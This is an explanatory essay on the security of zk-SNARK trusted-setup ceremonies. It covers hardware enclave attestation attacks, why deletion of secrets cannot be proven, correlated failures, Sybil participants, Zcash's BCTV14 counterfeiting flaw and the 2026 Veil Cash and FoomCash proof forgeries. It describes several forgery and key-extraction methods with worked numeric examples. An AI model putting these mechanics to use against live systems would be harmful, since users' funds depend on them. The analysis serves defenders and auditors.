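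*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chip maker AMD's version and lists what its users still have to trust. They rely on AMD's manufacturing, key handling and firmware. They also rely on the program itself, because an attestation identifies the code without showing that it is correct. A program with a predictable random-number generator would receive an equally valid attestation.

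AMD's design also assumes that whoever has the machine will not physically attack it. This is reasonable for a cloud company renting out computers in a guarded building. But in a ceremony where participants use their own machines, each participant has physical access, and outsiders don't want to rely on the participant's word.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that insert a small circuit between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit the fact that memory encryption on server processors always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

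In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe using this to steal the key that signs Intel's attestations. To sign a report, the program multiplies a curve point by a secret one-time number. It first computes a table of small multiples of the point, then works through the number a few bits at a time, looking up the matching entry at each step. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry and watched which ones the program used. This revealed the one-time number, from which they could calculate the signing key without decrypting anything.

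The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They took attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, then used them to sign valid-looking reports for programs running without protection. They also extracted signing keys from protected programs on AMD's newer processors. With a stolen attestation key, Bob could run a program that saved his secret and present a report saying that he had run the approved one. He could also try to read the secret directly, since contributing to a ceremony, like signing, involves multiplying curve points by secret numbers.

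Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system. This requirement hinders outsiders but not participants who own the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said that a software update could not change the encryption on existing processors.

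The usual response is to keep the machine away from the person running the program. Chuang and colleagues included BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum blocks, among the deployments they broke. Flashbots, one of its developers, replied that BuilderNet was not affected because its operators had to use approved cloud providers, whose facilities an attacker could not easily enter. A ceremony could have the same rule, but outsiders would then have to trust the cloud company instead of the participant.

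Attacks published in 2026 weaken this defence too, because they don't require physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. These chips derive their signing keys by repeatedly hashing a built-in seed, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. Someone who steals one version's key can hash it further to get older keys, but can't recover newer ones. Shen and Qin extracted the seed using only software, which let them forge attestations for every firmware version, including fully patched ones. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes another attack, Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations.

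These discoveries also cast doubt on older attestations. Shen and Qin believe they were the first to exploit a firmware flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. But a participant who had worked out the method earlier could have forged a report that everyone accepted at the time.

A contribution from a TEE can still be useful alongside ordinary ones, since an attacker would have to defeat the hardware as well as corrupt the other participants, but it is a poor replacement for them. Wang and colleagues mention proposals to run a whole setup inside one protected processor. This would make the manufacturer a single point of failure, which a ceremony is meant to avoid.

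### Cameras, witnesses and blowtorches

The participants in Zcash's first ceremony filmed themselves and destroyed hardware. This makes lying harder, because a dishonest participant has to fake the process convincingly and may need to corrupt witnesses. But footage can't show what happened off camera or whether a laptop's firmware saved a copy of the secret.

Todd had cameras running in his car for much of that weekend, but he switched them off just before generating his secret, as a sensible precaution against side-channel attacks. The footage therefore lacks the moment a sceptic would most want to see. He was also wary of bringing in more observers, because each could tamper with the equipment and a skilled magician could fool them anyway. He told readers that he could not prove the participants hadn't colluded to keep the key.

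Destroying a machine proves even less about copies that have already left it, though it does protect against someone recovering data from the remains. Todd used a blowtorch because, as he understood it, an advanced attacker might still read a memory chip that had only been cut up, whereas enough heat lets the stored charge escape. But a participant who had derived the secret from a memorised sentence could burn the computer in front of honest witnesses and later recreate the secret by typing the same sentence into a new one.

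### Secrets that nobody can copy

Quantum physics removes the other assumption, that Bob can copy his secret. A photon can store a bit in its polarisation in two ways, either as horizontal or vertical, or as one of two diagonals. Measuring the photon the way the bit was stored gives the bit, while measuring it the other way gives a random answer and destroys the bit. Nobody can copy a photon perfectly without knowing which way was used.

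Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020). The sender prepares photons, some polarized horizontally or vertically and others diagonally, and keeps a list of which is which. The bits in the horizontal and vertical photons act as a key to the message, and the diagonal photons serve as a test. To prove deletion, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and reports the results. This destroys the key, and the sender checks the results for the diagonal photons.

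Suppose photons 1 and 3 are upright and hold the key bits 1 and 0, while photons 2 and 4 are diagonal and hold the test bits 0 and 1. An honest recipient measures all four diagonally, which gives random answers for 1 and 3 but the correct test bits for 2 and 4. A cheat who measures all four upright learns the key bits but has to guess the test bits, and passes one time in four. With 200 test photons, the chance of passing falls to about one in 10⁶⁰. The cheat can't measure only the key photons upright, because the sender hasn't revealed which they are. Once the recipient has passed the test, the message stays unreadable even if the list of which photons were upright leaks.

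*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (James Bartusek and Dakshita Khurana, 2023) shows how to add this property to many kinds of encryption. After a valid deletion, even unlimited computing power would not recover the message. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (Alexander Poremba, 2023) presents a scheme in which a quantum computer can calculate with encrypted data and later prove that it deleted the data. All three papers are theoretical, and Wang and colleagues likewise describe quantum proofs of deletion as theoretically possible in specific settings. All the ceremonies in their survey used variants of the ordinary protocol with classical secrets.

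A quantum proof of deletion would be hard to use in a ceremony because the recipient proves the loss of something that somebody else prepared. If an outsider prepared the participant's secret, the outsider would know it. If participants prepared their own, they would know how each photon was prepared and could write everything down.

Participants also have to multiply curve points by their secrets. Reading a secret out so that an ordinary computer could do this would turn it back into copyable data. Multiplying without reading it would require a large, reliable quantum computer. But the same multiplication is the main step in Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for recovering the number hidden in a curve point, so someone with such a machine could probably calculate τ from the public string even if every participant had deleted their secret.

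The public string also rules out the strongest form of the guarantee, that even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot recover the secret. Bartusek and Khurana's deleted message has this protection, but the published powers of tau determine τ, so such an attacker could always compute τ from them.

### What deletion still achieves

Alice can be fairly confident that no copy survives, but she can't give others the same confidence. An AI agent in her place could be less sure, because its host may log the agent's actions.

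Once Alice has deleted the secret, nobody can force it out of her. Deletion does less to protect Alice herself, because she can't prove to anyone, including a kidnapper, that the secret is gone. Todd warned Wilcox before the ceremony that merely inviting people to take part could put them in danger.

Bob's copy stays dangerous as long as people use the string. He might sell it when he needs money, or someone might find it on an old memory card after his death. An attacker who needs several such copies can collect them over many years.

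An attacker who gets every participant's secret could go unnoticed. Anyone who knows τ can prove it by publishing τ, since others can multiply the starting point by it and compare the result with the string. But a forger would earn more by keeping τ secret, so nobody having published it is only weak evidence that nobody has it. A prize for revealing τ would help only if the prize were worth more than the forgeries.

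Ceremonies use many participants because none of them can prove deletion. Suppose an outsider gives each of ten participants a 50% chance of having deleted their secret. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one did is 1,023 in 1,024, or about 99.9%. But the 50% figure and the independence are both the outsider's judgements, and the transcript can't confirm either.

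## When do many participants count as one?

Multiplying ten 50% chances together assumes that the participants fail independently. If an attacker gets each participant's secret with probability p, and the failures are independent, all n participants fail with probability pⁿ. The estimate Todd gave CoinDesk puts his own p between 0.1 and 0.5. If that range held for all six participants in Zcash's first ceremony, the chance that all of them failed would be 1.6% at p = 0.5 and one in a million at p = 0.1. Todd was guessing, and only about himself, so these numbers merely illustrate the formula.

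Now add a cause that defeats everyone at once, such as a flaw in a program they all ran. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. If it occurs with probability c, the chance that no secret survives is

c + (1 − c)·pⁿ.

The table uses p = 0.5.

| Participants | No shared cause | c = 0.1% | c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.1% | 25.8% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
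| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 141,416 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

When c is 1%, a ceremony with seven or more participants is more likely to fail from the shared cause than from every participant failing separately. Increasing the number of participants from ten to 141,416, the size of Ethereum's ceremony, lowers the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Keeping ten participants and halving c lowers it to 0.6%.

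### What participants can share

The best-documented shared cause is a broken random-number generator in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Weimer (2008), in Debian's official advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, credits Luciano Bello with finding the fault. The broken version of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, started its generator from only the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. According to Debian, this left only 32,767 possible random streams for each type of computer. The fault had been producing weak keys since September 2006, about 20 months before the advisory.

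This happened eight years before Zcash's first ceremony, but the effect the fault would have had on a ceremony is easy to calculate. An attacker can test guesses against the public record of each contribution separately, so the numbers of guesses needed for each participant are added, not multiplied. Six participants with the same type of computer would require at most 197,000 guesses. For 141,416 participants, the total would be 4.6 billion, about as many as it takes to try every 32-bit seed for one person.

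Rolling dice to choose the secret would not have protected it on a faulty machine. Debian warns that merely using a strong DSA key on such a machine could reveal the key, because every signature also needs a fresh throwaway number. The proof of knowledge in a ceremony has the same weakness. In the earlier example, participant 3 had the secret 5 and the throwaway number 10, and answered the challenge 6 with 40. Anyone who guesses the 10 can compute the secret as (40 − 10)/6 = 5.

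The Debian fault also affected many programs by different authors, including OpenSSH, OpenVPN, Tor and several mail servers, because they all used the same library, OpenSSL. MIT's version of the Kerberos login system appears to have escaped because it had its own cryptographic code, while a rival version, Heimdal, relied on OpenSSL. The number of separate libraries therefore matters more than the number of programs. In Ethereum's ceremony, four of the seven command-line programs shared a library. A faulty compiler, which Todd worried about in Zcash's case, could affect even programs with separate libraries, though nobody has shown that one compromised a ceremony.

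Hardware can also be a shared cause. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors described earlier exploit the design of the chips, so participants who all use one vulnerable model share its weakness. People who rent computers may share even more. In *Heading off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues cite an incident at Amazon in which a glitch on one storage server disabled a service across an entire region and took down other customers' virtual machines. That incident interrupted service and isn't known to have exposed any secrets. In a ceremony, the equivalent would be an intruder or a dishonest employee who could read the memory of every machine at one cloud company. Using several companies may not help as much as it seems, because they may depend on a common supplier. Zhai (2015) notes that customers can't identify such dependencies, since no cloud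 provider will disclose them.

No ceremony is publicly known to have failed because its participants shared a government or employer, so this concern is theoretical. A government could order all participants in its territory to save their secrets and say nothing, if it acted before they deleted them. Wang and colleagues recommend spreading participants around the world so that nobody can easily reach them all. This makes coercion harder, but governments can cooperate or act abroad.

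An employer has similar influence. In Zcash's first ceremony, the company could have pressured three of the six participants: Wilcox, its adviser Miller, and Hinch, whose firm it had hired. It would still have needed the secrets of the other three, including its critic Todd. This mix of interests made collusion within the Zcash team harder. Wang and colleagues say it prevented collusion, but that is too strong because Wilcox had picked all the other participants.

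### Do separate programs fail separately?

Using several programs lowers c only if they have different faults. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Predictions of its reliability assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

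Working from the same specification, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

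Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Having programmers from different universities didn't help much either. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected by chance.

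Some of the student programmers had made the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

A ceremony tolerates more failures than a majority vote because an attacker succeeds only if every program fails. The benefit can be roughly calculated from Knight and Leveson's published counts. Their average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while three programs picked at random would all have failed on about 1.1 in a million, a rate more than 600 times lower. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been more than four million times lower. The exact factors don't carry over to ceremonies, where attackers look for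 flaws instead of waiting for random inputs to trigger them.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the technique, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. They objected that the student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment with six programs had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not reported testing whether failures coincided. Faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which makes programs more alike. A detailed specification makes programs compatible but steers programmers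 toward one design, a trade-off that ceremony organisers also face.

The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. This answers the objection about method fairly well, although all these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their problem, and accepted that more versions might still achieve the required reliability. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are experimenting with them again, though programs from one model may share its mistakes.

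Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder, so everyone is more likely to get them wrong. A strong attacker similarly makes every participant more likely to fail. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of getting each secret, or strong, with a 90% chance. Each participant then has a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all six fail is one in a million against the weak attacker and 53% against the strong one, which averages to about 27%. If failures were independent, it would be 1.6%. Failures can be correlated in this way even if the participants share no software, hardware or employer, because they all face the same attacker.

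### Many names and one person

Many participants count as one if they are all the same person. Security researchers call such duplicates Sybil identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard they are to rule out when a computer receives information about others only through the messages they send. Without a trusted authority to confirm identities, the computer can require each one to complete a resource-intensive task, or it can accept identities that others vouch for.

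If every name has to complete a demanding computing task, a cheat can still use as many names as their computing power allows. Someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 people. All the names also have to do their tasks at the same time, since otherwise a cheat can finish one task and reuse the same machine for the next. Participants in a ceremony take turns, so their work doesn't show that they are different people. At 15 seconds each, one computer could have done the calculations for all 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's ceremony in about 25 days.

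Vouching has similar problems. If any three accepted names can vouch for a new one, a cheat who gets three names accepted can add as many more as they like. Even a cheat with one weak machine can get several false names accepted if honest participants test newcomers at different times. With 99 honest participants and three vouchers per name, Douceur's result allows 33 false names, because the cheat can present a different name to each group of three.

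Fake participants don't remove the protection that a real honest one provides. The person behind them knows all their secrets but not the honest participant's, just as the colluders in the earlier example lacked participant 2's.

But outsiders don't know whether participant 2 was honest, or even whether participant 2 was a separate person. Outsiders who are reassured by a long list are relying on something a cheat can control. When m people are behind n names, the chance that all of them fail is pᵐ, not pⁿ, and the transcript shows only n. With p = 0.5 and no shared causes, a list of 100 names could mean a risk of about one in 10³⁰ if every name is a separate person, or one in two if one person is behind them all. A few names that an outsider recognises and trusts are better evidence than the length of the list, however many strangers are also on it.

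Organisers can make it harder to take part under false names by requiring old accounts, as Ethereum's ceremony did. Addresses created during the ceremony would not qualify, but an attacker could still use old accounts or buy them from other people.

Charging for each contribution has a more predictable effect. At the prices quoted earlier for an on-chain string of 4,096 powers, contributing under a thousand false names would cost about $4,000 in shared batches or $392,000 one at a time. Even the higher price wouldn't stop a government, or a counterfeiter who expected to make millions, but it would put off most volunteers.

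Checking passports works best against duplicates, but it requires trusting whoever does the checking. A dishonest checker could invent participants, and a government could issue genuine passports to people who don't exist. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers either recommended some kind of certification or offered no solution. Even perfect checks would establish only that the participants are different people. A hundred people with verified passports could still work for the same company or use the same faulty website.

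### Estimating the effective number

Zhai and colleagues designed a system that searches cloud services for hidden dependencies by looking for risk groups, which are sets of components that would cause an outage if they all failed together. An outsider can adapt this method to a ceremony by listing each participant's software, libraries, source of randomness, hardware, employer and country, and treating names with the same owner as one participant. They would then look for combinations of failures that expose every secret, estimate how likely each failure is, and calculate the chance P that every secret is exposed.

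The effective number of participants is the number of fully independent people who would give the same risk:

effective number = log P / log p.

With p = 0.5 and c = 1%, 141,416 participants provide the same security as 6.6 independent ones. In the next table, ten people each have a 50% chance of failing on their own, and each program has a separate 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all its users' secrets.

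| Programs used | Chance that all ten fail | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| all ten use one program | 1.1% | 6.5 |
| eight use one, two use another | 0.36% | 8.1 |
| five use each | 0.17% | 9.2 |
| five use each, and both rely on a library with a 0.5% chance of a fatal flaw | 0.67% | 7.2 |

The effective number depends heavily on p. If participants are more careful, so that p is 0.1, and c is still 1%, the effective number for Ethereum's crowd falls from 6.6 to 2. The ceremony's risk is still 1%, but it now takes only two people this careful to match it. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore also give p.

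Nobody can measure the probabilities that go into P, because a ceremony happens once and its failure may leave no trace. Testing the software would not determine them either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high.

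The list of shared causes will also be incomplete. Participants may not know which libraries their programs use, and cloud companies keep their suppliers secret. Each shared cause the outsider misses makes the estimated effective number too high. The list can also go out of date during a ceremony. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that checks made before a system goes into service miss problems that later updates introduce. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the latest version of its ceremony website differed in minor ways from the one Sigma Prime had audited.

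These weaknesses matter less when organisers use the method to compare two plans. If all ten people in the table use one program, recruiting ten more who also use it raises the effective number only from 6.5 to 6.6. Moving five of the original ten to a separate program raises it to 9.2, or to 7.2 if the two programs share the flawed library.

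## What can fail even if a participant was honest?

If at least one participant in a ceremony was honest, nobody knows τ, but a verifier can still accept false proofs. Forgers don't need τ if the protocol publishes points it should have withheld, if a project skips part of its setup, or if the verifier uses a different string from the one the participants made. The first of these mistakes left Zcash open to counterfeiting for almost two years, and its six original participants could not have prevented it.

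### The extra points in Zcash's transcript

Sprout, the first version of Zcash, used a proof system called BCTV14, a faster variant of Pinocchio published in 2014. Its verifier can see some of the numbers in a statement, called public inputs, such as an amount leaving the private pool. The setup publishes a point for each public input and each private value. The prover multiplies the point for each private value by that value and adds up the results. The verifier does the same for the public inputs, using their claimed values. The most important checks use only the sum of these two totals.

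That alone would be unsafe, since a dishonest prover could claim a different public input and change their half to keep the sum the same. BCTV14 prevents this with another secret number, k, which the participants must also destroy. The prover must submit their half twice, once as it is and once multiplied by k. Nobody knows k, so a prover can do this only by combining points that the setup has already multiplied by k. The setup should publish such multiples only for the private values. By mistake, the instructions in the 2014 paper also produced them for the public inputs.

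In this example, k is 3 and there is one public input, whose point hides 5. The extra point therefore hides 3·5 = 15.

| Proof | Public input | Verifier's half | Prover's half | Sum | Prover's half times k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Altered | 6 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

To change the public input from 4 to 6, the cheat subtracts 2·5 from the prover's half. The last column must then fall from 90 to 60. The cheat doesn't know k, but can make this change by subtracting the extra point twice, since 90 − 2·15 = 60. According to *The infinite inflation glitch*, a post on the Vac research forum, a proof altered this way passes all five of the verifier's checks every time.

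*On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) showed that one valid proof was enough to make a proof for any other public input. In Zcash, this would have let a forger create unlimited private coins. Gabizon also proved that the system is secure without the extra points if the circuit's polynomials meet a certain condition.

Honest provers never used the extra points. As Electric Coin Company (2019) explained when it disclosed the flaw, the code library behind Sprout left them out of the parameter file, so nobody could forge proofs with the Zcash software alone. But the 2016 ceremony followed the paper, so the participants' computers calculated these dangerous points correctly. The company then published them in the transcript so that anyone could check the ceremony, but even a perfect check would only have confirmed that the calculation was correct.

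Experts overlooked the mistake for four years. The 2014 paper had no security proof of its own and relied on the proof for Pinocchio and the similarity between the two systems. *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* (Parno, 2015) identified a different error in the same line of work. Zcash's cryptographers later tried to write the missing proof and still didn't notice the extra points. Fuchsbauer copied the flaw into a scheme he adapted from BCTV14. The flaw doesn't affect his result that privacy survives a dishonest setup, because the extra points break only soundness.

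### Four people and a cover story

Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company, found the flaw on 1 March 2018. He told his colleague Sean Bowe, who confirmed it, and they told Zooko Wilcox. Wilcox asked his brother Nathan, the chief technology officer, to take the transcript offline. The company told the public that someone had deleted it by accident.

Gabizon suggested an emergency upgrade with new parameters. Bowe suggested hiding the fix in the planned Sapling upgrade by moving Sprout payments to Groth's proof system as well. The four chose Bowe's plan, so the people who contributed to phase 2 of the Sapling ceremony that summer unknowingly helped repair Sprout. The upgrade took effect on 28 October 2018. On 13 November, the company privately warned Horizen and Komodo, two other cryptocurrencies with the same flaw, and on 5 February 2019 it disclosed the flaw publicly.

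Secrecy was probably the right choice until October. Anyone who had saved the transcript could have learned from an announcement how to exploit the flaw, and the company had no replacement parameters ready. An emergency upgrade might have fixed the flaw sooner, but it would have alerted attackers to its existence. Neha Narula, who ran MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, similarly told Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, that just knowing a flaw exists could let someone exploit it fairly easily and anonymously.

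However, during almost eight months of secrecy, the company let people buy coins that it knew somebody might be counterfeiting, and it gave them a false explanation for the missing transcript. Without the transcript, outsiders could no longer check the ceremony. The four people who knew could also have forged coins. Nothing suggests that they did, but users had to trust them, even though the system was meant to work without trust in its developers.

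The company's treatment of other projects is harder to defend. On 18 November, Bowe rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs and posted it. Horizen finished its fix only in January, according to Hackett. If the new copy was complete, it made the extra points public again about two months before Horizen was safe.

Bitcoin Private, a smaller project with a market value of about $18 million, received no private warning and still appeared vulnerable on the day of the announcement. Electric Coin Company argued that its two warnings covered more than two thirds of the money at risk, and that telling more people would have endangered most of that money to protect a small remainder. This is a good reason for not telling everyone in November. But a day or two before it published, the company could have sent the smaller projects the same warning it gave Horizen and Komodo, which left out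 the technical details.

### Did anyone forge coins?

The company believes that nobody did. It says that few people had the expertise, that hardly anyone had downloaded the transcript, and that it searched the blockchain for traces an attack might have left and found none. The first two reasons make forgery less likely, but one capable person with a copy would have been enough.

The company's disclosure doesn't describe the footprint. One possible sign is a proof that shares six of its eight points with a published proof, because the method above changes only two. A forger could avoid this by making a new genuine proof each time and submitting only the altered version. The Zcash team admitted to Hackett that it couldn't be completely certain.

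Zcash hides the amounts inside the private pool, so looking there doesn't help. But Electric Coin Company's *Turnstile Enforcement Against Counterfeiting* explains that coins can enter or leave the pool only if the payment publicly reveals the amount, so anyone can keep a running total of the coins that should still be inside. A turnstile is a rule that this total must never fall below zero.

Suppose honest users have put 100 coins into the pool. A forger creates 50 counterfeit coins inside it and withdraws 50. The pool's recorded total falls from 100 to 50, as it would after an honest withdrawal. Honest users still think they have 100 coins, but the turnstile will let only 50 more out, so the first to withdraw get their money and the rest are blocked. The forger has in effect stolen from the users who were slowest to withdraw, even though the number of coins outside the pool has stayed within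 its proper limit.

People would discover this forgery only if the pool's total reached zero while someone still wanted to withdraw. If the owners of 50 coins had lost their keys, that might never happen. The company noted that the total had stayed positive, which is consistent with either no forgery or a moderate amount of it.

In the forum thread *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, one user pointed out that the Sprout pool then held about 200,000 coins. At most that many coins, genuine or forged, could still leave the pool. But the figure doesn't limit how many forged coins had already left, because any such withdrawals would also have lowered the total.

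The turnstile began as a company policy. In February 2019, *Prohibit Negative Shielded Chain Value Pool Balances* (Bowe and Hopwood, 2019) set it out as a rule for the network's software to enforce. The Zcash Foundation describes its purpose as keeping the supply of new coins fixed even if a private pool has a flaw. The company's policy, as quoted by a user in *How does turnstile defense against counterfeiting work*, warns that honest users would permanently lose any legitimate funds left in that pool. The issue came up again in 2026, when developers at Shielded Labs said that fixing a flaw in the newer Orchard pool did not prove its coins were genuine, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply*.

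### A phase 2 with no participants

In February 2026, people drained Veil Cash, which hid the link between deposits and withdrawals, and FoomCash, which ran a lottery. Both small projects used Groth's proof system and had made their parameters with snarkjs, a popular free program, without collecting any phase 2 contributions. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains why skipping these contributions let anyone forge a proof.

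Written with hidden numbers, the verifier's equation in Groth's system is

A·B = α·β + V·γ + C·δ.

A, B and C are the three points of the proof. The verifier computes V from the public inputs, and the Greek letters come from the setup. A dishonest prover would choose a C that cancels V·γ, but this requires multiplying V by −γ/δ, and in a proper setup nobody knows that ratio.

The snarkjs program sets γ to 1 and leaves δ at a placeholder of 1 until phase 2 contributors multiply in their secrets. If nobody contributes, γ/δ stays at 1, and the cheat can set C = −V, which leaves A·B = α·β. The verification key, the set of points a verifier uses, includes the points that hide α and β, so the cheat copies them as A and B. For example, if α = 3, β = 5 and V = 20, the left side of the verifier's equation is 3·5 = 15 and the right side is 15 + 20 − 20 = 15.

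The cheat never learns α or β, so honest contributions to phase 1 don't prevent the forgery, however many there are. Security also depends on at least one honest contributor in phase 2. If the only contributor had used the secret 2 and kept it, that person would know that γ/δ is 1/2 and could forge proofs in the same way with C = −V/2.

The Veil Cash attacker withdrew 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) 29 times in one transaction without depositing anything. Each withdrawal needs a new serial number to show that nobody has already claimed the deposit, and the attacker made these numbers up. According to DefiLlama, a site that tracks such projects, this happened on 20 or 21 February and the coins were worth about $5,700. Less than a week later, two people used the same method on FoomCash, which ran on Ethereum and on Base, a separate network connected to it. They took more than 99.9% of FoomCash's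 tokens on each network.

The table follows Rekt News' *Default Settings* and *The Unfinished Proof* (2026). Rekt News publishes work by anonymous authors, but much of its reporting comes from public transactions.

| Target | Amount | Taken by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil Cash, 0.1 ETH pool | 2.9 ETH | unknown attacker | attacker later returned it |
| Veil Cash, other pools | 2.025 ETH | Decurity, a security firm | rescued and returned |
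| FoomCash on Base | about $320,000 | a researcher called duha | kept as a bounty |
| FoomCash on Ethereum | about $1.94 million | Decurity | $1.84 million returned, $100,000 kept as a fee |

Decurity's two drains were rescues. The first Veil Cash drain looks like an attack, although nobody knows why the attacker gave the money back. The FoomCash drain on Base is harder to classify, because zkSecurity calls it a rescue but duha, who carried it out, is on zkSecurity's team. FoomCash had publicly offered its tokens on Base to anyone whose code could take them, so it is more accurate to say duha won a prize. According to Rekt News, FoomCash first demanded 90% of the money back and then gave in.

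Published accounts differ more on the losses than on the events. For Veil Cash, zkSecurity gives 5 ETH in its summary and 2.9 ETH in its main text. The larger figure probably includes the 2.025 ETH that Decurity rescued, which would bring the total to 4.925 ETH.

zkSecurity puts the amount taken from FoomCash at $1.4 million in one place and $1.5 million in another. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counts at least $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base, while Rekt News reports a total of $2.26 million, the sum of the money returned, the bounty and the fee. Converted from the smallest unit, zkSecurity's figures come to about 24.3 trillion tokens, the same as Rekt News's total, so the sources must have valued the tokens at different prices. After the money was returned, FoomCash was still about $420,000 short.

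### A string from a single party

A project can also complete its setup with only one participant, so that no one else's honesty protects it. Linea, an Ethereum rollup, uses Plonk, which needs only a universal string. Auditors from Consensys reviewed its verifier in May and June 2023, before the main network launched. Their report, *Linea Plonk Verifier* (2023), lists as a critical finding that a single party had created the string. That party could have kept τ and forged proofs about every transaction on the rollup.

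The auditors called this a toy string and wrote that the team would replace it for the launch with the string from Ignition, a ceremony run by the privacy company Aztec. Wang and colleagues list 176 contributions to Ignition. Even if all of them were honest, they could not make Linea's verifier any safer until the team replaced the toy string.

Consensys marks the finding as "acknowledged", while it marks several others as "fixed". The audit is therefore evidence that the team knew about the problem and planned to solve it, but not that they made the switch. The deployed contract can settle this, because a Plonk verifier stores the point [τ]₂, which must match the one at the end of Ignition's transcript if the verifier uses Ignition's string.

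The verifier had other faults that changing the string would not have fixed. The auditors found that the contract ran a pairing check and then ignored the result, so it would have accepted some invalid proofs. The developers corrected this. Their only test had not revealed the fault because it used a valid proof, which a working contract would also have accepted.

### What a relying party can check

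Someone who is thinking of putting money into such a system can check four things, or find out whether anyone independent has done so.

| What to check | How | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | verify every contribution in each phase and look for people you trust | a missing phase or a broken chain |
| Deployed key | compare the points in the live verifier with the end of the transcript | leftover placeholders, as at Veil Cash and FoomCash |
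| Source of the parameters | find out which ceremony produced the string and how many people had contributed when the project copied it | a string made by one party, as in Linea's test version |
| Circuit | derive the key from the published circuit and compare it with the deployed one | a verifier that enforces different rules from the ones people reviewed |

The second check would have taken minutes at Veil Cash or FoomCash, because each contract displayed the same point twice. After the attacks, zkSecurity asked the security firm Dedaub to scan many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for this pattern. Dedaub found no other affected verifier holding significant funds. Two different points show only that somebody changed δ, and that could be one person who kept the secret, so the transcript still needs to be checked.

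An audit doesn't necessarily cover any of this. Pashov Audit Group had reviewed Veil Cash, but Rekt News reports that the verifier was out of scope. zkSecurity admitted that the same could have happened to one of its own clients, because projects often don't share their deployment with auditors. It now intends to insist on seeing the deployment.

Deriving the key from the circuit proves that the verifier enforces the published equations, but those equations can also be wrong. In 2019, a coding error in a widely used circuit library put Tornado Cash's funds at risk. The code calculated the output of a hash function but, because of one wrong symbol, didn't add the equation that would have forced provers to use that output, so a prover could have used any value instead. The Tornado Cash team exploited the bug before anyone else could.

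None of these checks would have revealed the BCTV14 flaw. In 2017, Zcash's transcript was consistent, its software used the parameters from the ceremony, and the mistake was not in the circuit. To catch it, someone had to check whether a security proof covered every point the ceremony published, including those the software never used. The later proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues for Groth's system covers all of these points, because it assumes an attacker can see everything the participants publish.

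## How does one honest party compare with an honest majority?

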